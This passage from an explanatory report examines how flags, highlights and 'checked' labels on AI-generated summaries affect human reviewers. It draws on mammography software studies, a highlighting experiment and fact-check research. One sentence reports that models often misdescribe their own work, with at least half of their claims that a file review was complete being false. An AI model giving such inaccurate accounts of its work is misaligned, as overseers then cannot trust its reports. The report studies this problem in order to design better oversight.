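One safeguard is to show the software's marks only after a first reading. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to review the images before they see the marks, and radiologists must not dismiss their own findings because the software left them unmarked. The German screening system described earlier also held back its alerts until after the first reading. For an AI report, people would read the summary once without flags before seeing them. This would help readers stay alert to problems in unflagged claims, but it would give up much of the time that flags could save.

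Errors can also escape notice because they are rare. *The message matters* (2024) reviews laboratory research in which people missed a larger share of targets as they became rarer. Half the cases in the study by Alberdi and colleagues contained cancer, while *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) puts the usual rate at under 1%. As AI reports become more accurate, overseers may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors, with or without flags.

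### Highlights that make an answer look supported

Some marks are meant to show where a statement comes from. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models tag the key facts in a question, then the same facts where they appeared in the answer. The reader saw the tagged facts in matching colours. The colours show that a number came from the question, but not that the model used it correctly.

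In one study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw the answers either with highlights or without them.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

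Students worked faster with highlights but accepted many more wrong answers. Results varied widely between students. By a rough calculation from the reported spread, the 5.7-point gain on right answers could easily be chance, but the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise accuracy in ordinary use, because models are usually right. On these figures, they would do so if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. In every 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, students would wrongly reject about five fewer right ones and accept nearly two more wrong ones. The highlights would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For a bank deciding on loans, accepting a wrong answer could easily do more harm than that.

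### Three labels instead of one

The "TRUE" stamps suggest that AI reports could label every claim as checked, not checked or doubted. In the opening example, the summary would mark revenue as not checked because the AI could not open the filing, and the debts as doubted because a digit was smudged. The analyst would no longer have to guess what a missing flag meant.

In the earlier calculation, with four of 20 claims examined, an unflagged claim had an 8.4% chance of being false. That figure combines claims that passed a check, which have a 1.1% chance of being false, with claims that nobody examined, which still have a 10% chance. Labeling each claim as flagged, passed or unexamined would let the analyst use the remaining checks on the unexamined ones.

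But the staff number in the same summary would be labeled "checked", because the system opened the right filing but copied the figure from the wrong column. Without a label, the analyst might have looked it up. Pennycook and colleagues never put a "TRUE" stamp on a false headline, so their study didn't measure how much harm a wrong label does. The nearest evidence is from the highlights in the *HoT* study, which suggest that a sign of support on a wrong answer can do considerable harm.

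How many false "checked" labels an analyst can tolerate depends on the cost of a check. Suppose a check costs $30 and a missed error costs $1,000, so a claim is worth checking if it has more than a 3% chance of being false. If every "checked" label is true, the analyst should skip checking the labeled claims. If the system also labels claims it never examined, the average risk among labeled claims rises, and it passes 3% once about 21% of the labels are false. Beyond that point, an analyst who trusts the label does worse than one who ignores it and checks everything.

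Models often exceed that rate when they describe their own work. In the file reviews described earlier, at least half of the claims that a review was complete were false. A "checked" label is therefore safer if software generates it from the log of tool calls. Even then, the label should name the comparison, such as "matches the staff table in the 2024 filing", because the analyst can test that statement and could easily read "checked" alone as "correct".

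The third label, "not checked", could also make analysts too wary of the claims that carry it, most of which are true. When "TRUE" stamps appeared, people were less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp (35.2%, compared with 40.9% when there were no stamps at all). It is also unclear how long such labels influence people, since *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that few studies have followed the effect of fact-checks on true statements over several weeks.

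### Too many flags

A system can miss fewer errors by flagging more claims, but each extra flag takes the reader's time. In the test with 19 radiologists, the software made 340 marks on 120 cases, and only about 5% of the marks were on a cancer. It marked 82% of the cases without cancer, so a radiologist could learn almost nothing about whether a woman had cancer from the fact that her case was marked.

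Radiologists can still benefit from software marks that they nearly always dismiss. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study in which radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks, yet the number of cancers found rose by 19.5% after the software was introduced. The share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. A high dismissal rate does not prove that radiologists have stopped looking, because they were right to dismiss most of the marks.

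Following a flag is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the effort. In mammography, a precision of 2% or 3% may be enough. Flags on a loan summary need higher precision, because opening a filing takes longer and a missed error usually does less harm. An analyst who finds that most flags aren't worth the time will start to skip them, including the few that mark real errors.

*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) tested a browser tool that highlights faulty arguments in online comments. In the study of 18 people, information overload came up as a possible problem, along with overreliance and the risk that unmarked comments would seem sound. None of these studies varied the number of flags while keeping their precision the same, so they can't show how many flags it takes before readers stop paying attention.

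Three labels could make the problem worse if the system examined little, because most of the page would be marked "not checked". A designer could put the unexamined claims in a single line at the end and keep marks in the text for specific doubts. The analyst would then see that 16 of 20 claims were unexamined without reading 16 separate warnings.
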